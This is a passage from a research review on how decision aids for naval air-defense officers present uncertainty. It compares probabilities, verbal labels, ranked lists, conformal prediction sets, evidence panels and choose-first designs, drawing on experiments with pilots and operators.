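Endsley and Kiris adapted their driving problems from work that Selcon published in 1990. His participants made driving and navigation decisions with and without probabilities beside the options. When the probabilities clearly separated the options, people decided faster, felt more confident, and remembered the details of the problem just as well. People took longer to decide when the probabilities were very close. Endsley and Kiris add that these decisions were slower than those made without probabilities.

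Probabilities may slow an officer down when two tracks are nearly tied. An officer with a ranked list sees only that track 2063 is first and opens it, while one who sees 0.71 for that track and 0.69 for track 2041 has to decide whether the difference is meaningful.

The value of that hesitation depends on what information the officer has that the machine lacks. Suppose exactly one of two tracks is an attacker, and the machine gives 51% to the first and 49% to the second. A late report then arrives that is twice as likely if the second track is the attacker as it is if the first one is. That raises the second track to 66%, so the officer should now look at it first. If the machine had started at 90% and 10%, the same report would raise the second track only to 18%, and the first track would still rank higher. A small piece of outside information is most likely to change the right choice when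 the probabilities are nearly tied.

An officer with no such knowledge gains nothing by hesitating, and may spend ten seconds comparing 0.71 with 0.69 only to open 2063 anyway.

Labels handle this case fairly well, unless the cutoff between two labels falls between the two scores. If both tracks are labeled High, the officer can pick the nearer one. A designer could avoid the cutoff problem by keeping the ranked list and giving the same range of ranks to tracks whose scores are too close to separate, such as "1–2" beside both 2063 and 2041. Selcon's result suggests this might save time, but he didn't test it.

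### Confidence that changes from case to case

Navy researchers asked for displays of uncertainty long before these experiments. In *Analytic Procedures for Designing and Evaluating Decision Aids*, Miller, Morris and colleagues (1980) studied the Naval Tactical Data System, which collected radar tracks and shared them between ships. Enlisted operators turned ambiguous radar signals into symbols, and every later decision depended on their judgment. The system gave them no way to record their confidence, so a doubtful identification looked the same on another ship's screen as a certain one.

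Miller and colleagues thought that handling uncertainty was probably the most fundamental improvement a designer could make to air-defense aids. They expected the objection that crews already had too much data, but argued that crews were working out the uncertainties in their heads anyway, so a simple display could save them effort. This is plausible, but Endsley and Kiris later found that percentages could slow users down, so whether a display saves effort depends on its format.

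The best evidence that confidence information can improve performance comes from a study of aircraft icing. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, where a neural network helped them detect and respond to ice. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

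The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They also judged the aid's accuracy more correctly and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Those reversals matter for anchoring, because Liebhaber and Feher's participants tended to keep their first idea of what an aircraft was. However, a pilot with enough altitude can undo a wrong response to ice, but a crew can't always undo a missile launch, so an air-defense officer would have to see the aid's confidence fall before deciding to fire.

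A made-up example shows how case-by-case confidence can help. An aid is right 80% of the time, and a pilot working alone is right 75% of the time. A pilot who knows only these averages does best by always following the aid. Now suppose the display shows that the aid is 95% reliable in half the cases and 65% reliable in the other half. The pilot can follow it in the first half, use their own judgment in the second, and be right 85% of the time overall.

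This gain disappears if the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the pilot. If the pilot's own accuracy drops to 60% when the aid's confidence is low, following the aid is still the better choice every time. Confidence information improves a decision only if the person has a better option than following the aid when its confidence is low, such as checking another sensor or waiting for more data.

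McGuirl and Sarter compared updated confidence with a single overall figure, not with ranks. Their result supports adding confidence to an aid but doesn't show that confidence should replace the ranking.

### Uncertainty in the air picture

Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, tested a task much closer to a warship's. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritized targets in an air-defense scenario. The scenario had 119 targets, according to *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, an Australian defense review by Chung and Wark (2016). One group had an ordinary display, while the other saw a semi-transparent circle around each uncertain position, lines whose thickness reflected the accuracy of values such as altitude, and a track quality score from 0 to 1.

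The group that saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification. It also labeled more targets as hostile or suspect and gave higher priorities. The display had no significant effect on correct detections, missed threats, false alarms, decision time, workload or confidence.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake. This is sensible when they are deciding which aircraft to watch, but dangerous when they are deciding which to shoot. The crew of the Vincennes also interpreted ambiguous evidence as a threat. The experiment found no significant rise in false alarms, but this is only slightly reassuring, because with about 11 people in each group it could easily have missed one.

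If an officer marks 40 of 119 targets as high priority instead of 20, each one also gets less attention. A ranked list avoids this problem because only one track can be first, however worried the operator is.

An operator who settles on an identity in fewer attempts may have understood the data better or may have stopped reconsidering. The accuracy scores don't show which, because they didn't change significantly.

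How a display shows uncertainty seems to matter as much as whether it shows it. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which icons for friendly and hostile contacts became more blurred and blended as the contact's identity became less certain. Participants did better with the blurred icons alone than with a number alone or with both together. The number repeated what the icon already showed, so adding it probably just gave people more to read.

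In another experiment in the same review, Omodei and colleagues gave one group of decision-makers more detailed information than another. The group with more detail made worse decisions but thought it had done better. Since people can misjudge what helps them, air-defense officers' preference for verbal labels over numbers is weak evidence that labels work better, although the decision times of Endsley and Kiris's participants also favored labels.

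### Lists that grow with uncertainty

Recent experiments have tested a different kind of list. A *prediction set* contains every answer that a model can't rule out at a chosen error rate, so it is short when the evidence is clear and long when it isn't. The usual method for building one is *conformal prediction*. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the steps, which are easy to follow with invented aircraft data:

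1. The designer collects 99 tracks whose true identity is known and that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each track, the designer subtracts the model's score for the true identity from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. For a 10% error rate, the designer sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new track, the aid lists every identity with a score of at least 0.15.

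If the model gives a new track a score of 0.92 for airliner and little for anything else, the set contains only "airliner". If the scores are 0.48 for airliner, 0.34 for fighter and 0.12 for patrol aircraft, the set is "airliner, fighter". On average, the set contains the true identity for at least 90% of new tracks, provided that they are like the 99 old ones. This percentage is the set's *coverage*.

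*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared these sets with fixed lists of the model's top three answers and with no help. It had 450 online participants, 50 for each combination of task and display. The sets and the top-three lists contained the correct answer about equally often, and both were unranked because neither showed the model's order or scores.

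| Task | Average size of the prediction set | Model's best answer correct | Accuracy with sets compared with lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 1.68 | 83.3% | Higher (*p* = .01, *d* = 0.5) |
| Emotions in online comments | 2.49 | 67.2% | Higher (*p* = .02, *d* = 0.4) |
| Types of name in a sentence | 1.82 | 91.1% | Higher (*p* = .0008, *d* = 0.7) |

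Here *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

These results favor variable-length lists over fixed-length ones, but they don't support leaving the lists unranked. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which makes them a single recommendation. In the emotions task, people would have been right 67.2% of the time if they had always accepted the model's best answer, eight points more than they achieved with the sets. The model alone was also more accurate than the people it assisted on the names task. People couldn't see which answer the model rated highest, and ranking the same sets might have closed some of the gap.

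A ranked version could also have led people to repeat more of the model's mistakes. In the photograph task, the model was poor at recognizing some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people tended to identify those objects less accurately with its sets than without help.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include a ranked list. They split 600 people equally into four groups. One group got no help, and the others saw either the model's best answer with a percentage, a ranked list of its top ten answers with percentages, or a prediction set. Each person labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four images were ordinary, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects such as snow, frost and blur.

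People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the ranked top ten on ordinary images, but more accurate with the sets on distorted images, which were unlike the model's training data.

The prediction sets in this experiment were also sorted, with the most likely labels first, so the reversal doesn't show that unranked lists are better when the model performs poorly. The sets differed from the top-ten lists in their length and lack of percentages. For the hardest distorted images, the top ten contained the correct label 20% of the time, while the prediction sets, which averaged 91 labels, contained it 90% of the time. A ranked list of 91 labels would have contained it about as often.

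The comparison therefore supports letting a list grow when the model is uncertain, but it provides little evidence about whether to rank the items. A set of 91 labels may help someone who has over a minute to study each image, as these participants did on average, but an officer with a minute to deal with several aircraft would probably ignore it.

A longer list can also lead people to abandon a correct first answer. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested prediction sets on cancer data, without human users. When the model's best answer was wrong, the set contained the right diagnosis in 79.7% of cases. Suppose an aid's best answer is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its sets contain the right answer in eight of the other ten. If people find the right answer in half of those eight, they correct four errors. If they also abandon the right answer in 5% of the 90 cases where the aid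 was right, they add four or five new errors.

Sets have a narrower use in air defense than these experiments might suggest, because each experimental task had one right answer. A set therefore suits the question "What is this aircraft?" better than "Which aircraft should we look at first?" An aid that listed every track it couldn't clear might list most of the tracks. The filtered list of missiles for a Tomahawk controller differs from these sets because every missile on it was included for meeting a fixed requirement, not because the model was uncertain.

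### Acting on a set without probabilities

Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't indicate how credible each item in it is. If an officer sees the set "airliner, fighter", the fighter could have a probability of 16% or 80%, and the officer still has to choose what to do.

One strategy is to choose the action whose worst case is least bad. Based on the two disasters of the 1980s, a rough estimate is 290 deaths if the officer fires on an airliner and 37 if the officer holds fire against an attacker. With these losses, an officer following this strategy would always hold fire, even if the aircraft is almost certainly an attacker. An officer minimizing expected deaths would fire once the probability of an attack passed 89%, but the set doesn't show whether it has. The real losses could be very different, since an attack might sink the ship.

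Relying on probabilities has the opposite weakness. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that committing to one action can work well on average when the model is reliable, but can cause catastrophic errors when the model misjudges rare events. Hostile aircraft are rare in most places warships sail. If the model puts the chance of an attack at 1% when it is really 20%, an officer who trusts the figure may dismiss the aircraft. A prediction set that still includes "fighter" would show the officer that the aircraft could be one.

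### What calibration requires

A percentage is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the aircraft it gives a 70% chance of being hostile, about 70% should turn out to be hostile. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Their final scores usually add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but Hullman and colleagues explain that scaling them this way doesn't make them match reality. Designers can adjust the scores if they have enough cases with known answers.

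Calibration and good ranking are separate properties. If 2% of aircraft are hostile, an aid that gives every track a 2% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Squaring all of a calibrated aid's probabilities would make them badly calibrated without changing the order of the tracks.

A poorly calibrated percentage can therefore mislead an officer in a way that a rank can't. Suppose the aid shows 97% confidence in its identification of a track but is right only 75% of the time when it shows that figure. The earlier calculation on when to check assumed a 60% chance of catching an error, a loss of 100 from an uncaught error and a loss of 2 from the delay. With those values, an officer who believes the 97% should skip the check, because it would prevent an expected loss of only 1.8. At the true figure of 75%, the check would prevent an expected loss of 15. An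 officer who saw only that the track ranked first would have no figure to justify skipping the check and would have to rely on the aid's general record.

Percentages are also more sensitive than ranks to a change in the situation. Let track A be the descending aircraft from the Bayesian example, whose descent was eight times as likely if it was hostile as if it was harmless. For track B, suppose the evidence is only four times as likely:

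| | Probability hostile if 2% of aircraft are | Probability hostile if 20% of aircraft are |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 14% | 67% |
| Track B | 8% | 50% |

If a war starts and the designer's figure of 2% is out of date, the display will show 14% for an aircraft that is probably hostile. Track A still ranks first, but the officer can't tell from the ranking that both tracks have become much more dangerous. The ranking can also be wrong if the change affects some tracks more than others, for example if the enemy starts to fly along civilian air routes.

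The coverage guarantee of a prediction set depends on the same assumption that new cases resemble old ones, and it holds only on average. Suppose 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile. Sets with 95% coverage can leave out the true identity of 50 aircraft, and those 50 could include all 20 hostile ones. An officer who reads "95%" as the chance that a particular set contains the true identity could therefore be badly wrong about the hostile aircraft.

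A small sample of known cases makes this worse. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced users to rely on too few cases, because it holds on average for a sample of any size. With 19 known tracks and a 90% target, about one sample in 20 would produce sets whose real coverage is below 78%. With 999 tracks, that threshold rises to about 88%.

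A designer could set a separate error-rate limit for hostile aircraft, but would need many known examples to test it. Even an aid that made no errors would have to be tested on 59 hostile tracks to show with 95% confidence that its error rate on such tracks is below 5%, and on 299 to show that it is below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) found the same problem with rare, severe medical conditions. None of its three image sets contained enough severe cases to support a 1% limit once the researchers had corrected for testing several claims, even if the model had made no errors.

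No navy is likely to have recordings of 299 real attacks that resemble the next one. Simulated attacks could be used to calibrate the aid's percentages, but only to the simulated enemy.

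## Which display features keep operators checking?

No navy can test an aid on hundreds of real attacks, so officers will have to catch some of its errors themselves. Designers can help by showing the evidence behind a score, having officers choose before they see the aid's recommendation, having the aid critique their choice, or leaving out the recommendation. The most direct evidence, which comes from airline pilots, gives reason to worry about ranked recommendations but doesn't establish which alternative is best.

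### Seven guidelines for a threat display

Liebhaber and Feher turned their research on threat assessment into seven display guidelines. For several of these guidelines, their only evidence is what officers said they wanted.

| Guideline | Experiments cited | Officers' stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Open a threat window beside the selected track | No | Yes |
| Show the rating graphically, with the words High, Medium or Low | Yes, on formats for probabilities | Yes |
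| Show how the rating has changed over time | Only on how people build a story from evidence | Yes |
| List every cue the algorithm uses, with its value | No | Yes |
| Put the most important cues first | Yes, on which cues personnel use and on order effects | No |
| Use bars to show what raises and lowers the rating | No | Yes |
| Provide a separate track priority list | No | Yes |

Even the experiments Liebhaber and Feher cite give limited support. For the High, Medium and Low labels, they cite a finding that words are easier to understand than numbers, but that study's title describes it as research on preferences. Another study found that graphics were better than words for judgments such as "more or less threatening", which supports a graph more than a label. A third found that graphics made people less willing to take risks, by their own account, but it isn't obvious which choice is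 less risky when an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship.

The order-effect experiments show that the order of evidence can change an officer's judgment, but they don't show that putting important cues first improves it. Liebhaber and Feher acknowledge that their cue order would not stop users from relying too much on the first few cues. This is partly why they added the bars, which let an officer see when a cue near the top of the list has little effect on the rating.

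In the guideline, a bar shows how far a value is from what the aid expected, but on the proposed screen it shows how much the value raises or lowers the threat rating. If the aid has assumed that a track is an enemy fighter and the track then sends a valid friendly signal, that signal is very unexpected but lowers the threat rating. An officer would therefore need to know whether a long bar means that a value is unexpected or that it has a large effect on the rating.

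The layout also makes it easy to skip the evidence, because the priority list doesn't show any. When an officer selects a track, a small window opens with its number, bearing, platform type and rating history. The officer has to expand this window to see the cues and bars, and the window covers only one track. To check whether track 2063 belongs above track 2041, the officer would have to expand the window for each and remember the first while reading the second.

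Liebhaber and Feher had not tested the display and wrote that it still needed a usability study. Such a study could show whether officers can find and read the bars. Researchers would also have to include some wrong ratings on purpose to learn whether the bars help officers catch them.

### Evidence for, evidence against and assumptions

The idea of listing evidence on both sides came from the TADMUS program. *Explanation-based decision support in real time situations* (Hair, Pickslay and Chow, 1992) describes SABER, a tool that constructs and evaluates alternative explanations for incoming data. Rummel showed officers a SABER window listing possible intents, the evidence for each and the assumptions each required. In the later prototype this became a panel called "basis for assessment".

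The officer selects a track and then one of three hypotheses: potential threat, non-threat or unknown. The panel sorts the data by how they bear on that hypothesis. With invented data for track 2063, it might contain:

| Hypothesis | Supporting evidence | Counter-evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential threat | Closing and descending; no reply to warnings | On a commercial air route | It carries a weapon |
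| Non-threat | On a commercial air route | Closing and descending; no reply to warnings | The pilot cannot hear the warnings |

The designers wanted to keep officers from committing too early to one assessment. Morrison and colleagues report that in earlier TADMUS experiments, some officers kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information. Hutchins and colleagues add that people tend to form only a few hypotheses from early data and find it hard to think of others. The panel shows officers the other hypotheses and the contradictory evidence. Officers can also use the listed assumptions to decide what to check next. If the threat hypothesis depends on a weapon that nobody has seen, the officer can send a friendly aircraft to look.

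The idea had some experimental support. Hutchins and colleagues cite research on Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. But the job and the display were both different in that research.

Nobody in the TADMUS program appears to have measured the effect of the panel alone on decisions. Hutchins and colleagues planned to test the modules individually, but the TADMUS trial tested them only together. Officers in that trial gave only their opinions of the panel. They said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

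One small result suggests that asking officers why their assessment might be wrong might get them to use the panel. In their eye-tracking study, Morrison and colleagues showed a tactical action officer still pictures of the display and asked six kinds of question, five times each. The officer looked at the panel in all five trials when asked why the officer's assessment might be wrong, but in only one of five when asked what priority a track should have.

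The panel was on the screen both times, so the difference came from the question. The question added little work, raising the average number of looks around the display from 7.0 to 8.8. Results from one officer viewing still pictures are weak evidence, but it would be easy to put "Why might this be wrong?" on the screen before a crew fires and see whether the crew catches more errors.

### Pilots choosing an airport

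Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared a ranked list with support that made no recommendation. Thirty-two professional pilots in a flight simulator had to choose an airport to divert to in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of a table of airports:

- a plain table, with no ranking or hints
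- a ranked table, with up to three recommended airports and colored highlights for criteria that an airport failed or barely met
- *continuous support*, which highlighted possible problems before and during the emergency but did not rank the airports
- a combination, with highlights before the emergency and the ranked table during it

The computer ranked the airports by a weighted sum of criteria, much as the weighted rules rank threats. In the third situation, Hamburg had closed and the computer ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative, but other flights to Hamburg would be diverting there too, and the computer had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the computer used only the data in the table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

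| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Ranked table | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combination | 3 of 8 |

The ranked table did significantly worse than the plain one on the researchers' one-sided test (*p* = .02). A two-sided test gives *p* = .04, but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three versions with the plain table. The experiment also can't show that continuous support is safer than a ranking. The differences between six and four pilots (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .61) and between six and three (*p* = .31) could easily be chance.

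All eight pilots with the ranked table also considered options they had found themselves, such as by looking for familiar airports or asking what the airline preferred. Six still overlooked the traffic, so looking beyond the top of the list did not ensure that pilots noticed it. The airline may have added to Hanover's appeal, since it told pilots who asked that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. But it gave the same answer in every group, and seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin.

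Leaving out the ranking did not make pilots slower. After the engine failure, they decided 99 seconds faster with continuous support than with the plain table, and 119 seconds faster with the combination. They were 85 seconds faster with the ranked table, but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = .066). In the medical emergency, they were 82 seconds faster with the combination than with the ranked table alone, which was also not quite significant (*p* = .073). Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences after the airport closure, when the pilots had plenty of time.

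Timing started when pilots called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so these times exclude any time they spent attending to the highlights beforehand. An officer following 14 tracks may have less attention to spare for this than a pilot in cruise. Preparation can also go out of date. Dealing with the engine failure took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved well away from where the pilots had made their plans.

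Zhang and colleagues describe a tool for pathologists, built by Lindvall and colleagues, that also supports a decision without recommending one. It takes the pathologist to suspicious parts of an image but doesn't show whether it has classified them as tumor. The designers set it to miss as few tumors as possible, so a pathologist who finds no tumor in the suspicious parts can be fairly sure there is none in the rest. A naval version could take an officer through every track that might be a threat, in order of bearing. This would be practical with five such tracks but probably not with 40. Like the filter-only Tomahawk design, it would also depend on the filter not missing anything important.

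### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations often increase blind trust, so that people, even experts, accept more wrong advice. One reason seems to be that people don't think the explanations through. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find conditions under which explanations reduced overreliance, but Zhang and colleagues cite doubts about how often those conditions hold in practice.

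Their own experiment suggests that even an accurate explanation can mislead. Berlin had slightly wet runways, which the computer highlighted in red. Pilots with the plain table either called this harmless or didn't mention it. Many who saw the highlight also considered the runways safe but found the color hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn his attention to Hanover. This may be why half the pilots with continuous support overlooked the traffic, even though they saw no ranking that favored Hanover. But the increase from one pilot to four was not significant (*p* = .14), so the highlights may not have caused it.

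The evidence bars in a threat window could have the same effect. In the earlier example, the algorithm can't use the voice report from the airliner with engine trouble. The bars would correctly show that low altitude and a closing course raise the threat, but the report would not appear as counter-evidence. An officer who checked the high rank against the bars would find that they agreed, and might become more confident in the wrong answer.

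Bars are more useful when one of the inputs is faulty. If most of a track's rating comes from an altitude that the officer knows is out of date, the altitude bar will be the longest, and the officer can discount that cue or ask for a new reading. Bars don't help an officer find a missing value.

A list of assumptions may be better at revealing missing facts. The general warning that the computer considered only what was in the table did not stop six pilots from overlooking the traffic. A line beside Hanover reading "Assumes the airport has room" might have worked better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their pilots did want something similar, since seventeen asked what information the computer took into account and only four asked how it weighted the criteria. But someone has to think of each assumption in advance, and officers would learn to ignore a long list of obvious ones.

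### Choosing before the machine does

Another safeguard is to hide the machine's choice until the operator has made their own. Zhang and colleagues report that in earlier experiments this reduced overreliance but users disliked it. It also gives operators no help with their first choice.

Several of their pilots suggested it anyway. One compared it to good crew practice, in which a captain asks for the first officer's opinion before naming an airport, because the first officer will probably agree with whatever the captain names. The Air Force targeteers who argued with their ranked list had also typically worked out their own answers first.

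The airport experiment provides weak evidence of the same benefit. Three of the eight pilots with the ranked table ignored the recommendations and thought for themselves, and two of those three considered the traffic, while none of the other five did. But these three chose to ignore the recommendations, so they may already have been more careful people.

How much an officer gains from choosing first depends on what happens when the two choices differ. Suppose the machine picks the right track in 90 of 100 cases and an officer working alone does so in 70, and that their errors are independent:

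| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 63 |
| Only the machine | 27 |
| Only the officer | 7 |
| Neither | 3 |

An officer who always follows the machine is right 90 times. An officer who chooses first will differ from the machine in 34 cases where one of the two is right, and must settle at least 28 of them correctly to do better. An officer who always kept the first choice would be right only 70 times. Choosing first therefore helps only if the officer then has the time and information to find out why the two choices differ.

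Having officers state their judgment aloud could also worsen the problem that the TADMUS panel was meant to solve. An officer who has just told the crew that a track is hostile may find it harder to revise that judgment than one who has only read it on a screen. Asking for a provisional choice and one fact that would change it might reduce this risk.

*Critiquing* software waits for the operator's choice and comments only if it detects a problem. Operators still do their own thinking, and they have no recommendation to read when the software finds nothing wrong. With the figures above, software that flagged every disagreement would flag at least 27 wrong choices, but also seven correct ones. It would not flag a mistake that the officer and the software both made.

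Zhang and colleagues did not test critiquing, though some pilots wanted the computer to suggest criteria they had forgotten. A few used the ranked tables in a similar way, editing the criteria to see why the computer had not recommended their favorite airport. One could not change the recommendation and gave the decision more thought. Those who succeeded took the new ranking as confirmation of their choice, although they had changed the criteria until they got it. A critique that users can edit in this way could reassure them without checking their decision.

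### Ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes

Hutchins and colleagues describe officers who cycle through three or four contacts a minute, which leaves 15 to 20 seconds for each. Nobody has timed all these features on a warship, so the times below are estimates for an officer who is also responsible for other tracks.

| Feature | Cost | Ten seconds | One minute | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
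| High, Medium or Low label | A glance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rating history | 1–2 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priority list | A glance at the top, longer for the rest | Top lines only | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence bars | 5–10 seconds per track | Only if already open | For one or two tracks | Yes |
| Full list of 18 cues | About 30 seconds per track | No | For one track | Yes |
| Evidence and assumptions panel | 20–60 seconds per track, plus any follow-up | No | For one doubtful track | Yes |
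| Operator chooses first | 10–30 seconds, plus time to settle disagreements | No | Only with a few tracks | Yes |
| Critique of the operator's choice | Almost nothing if there is no objection, 10 seconds or more if there is | Only to stop a grave mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Highlights without a recommendation | Occasional glances beforehand | If the officer has kept up with them | Yes | Yes |

When a crew has only ten seconds to decide, it has to do most of its checking earlier. The crew can read the evidence on a possible airliner while the aircraft is still 60 km away and agree on what would change their minds. At 250 meters per second, the aircraft would take two minutes to come within 30 km. If its threat rating then jumps, the history graph will show when the rating changed, and the crew can concentrate on what is new.

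Safeguards that slow operators down can also cause harm. In the baseline experiment described by Hutchins and colleagues, most of the officers' serious errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship when an aircraft came within range to fire its weapons. Only two were improper engagements, and in both the officers had skipped required steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft. Requiring a written reason for every choice might prevent a few wrong shots but cause many more late responses. By the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, a designer should keep the demanding checks for decisions that the crew can't undo. An officer could open the top track with one click, but would have to see the counter-evidence and assumptions before firing at it, unless a missile was already too close.
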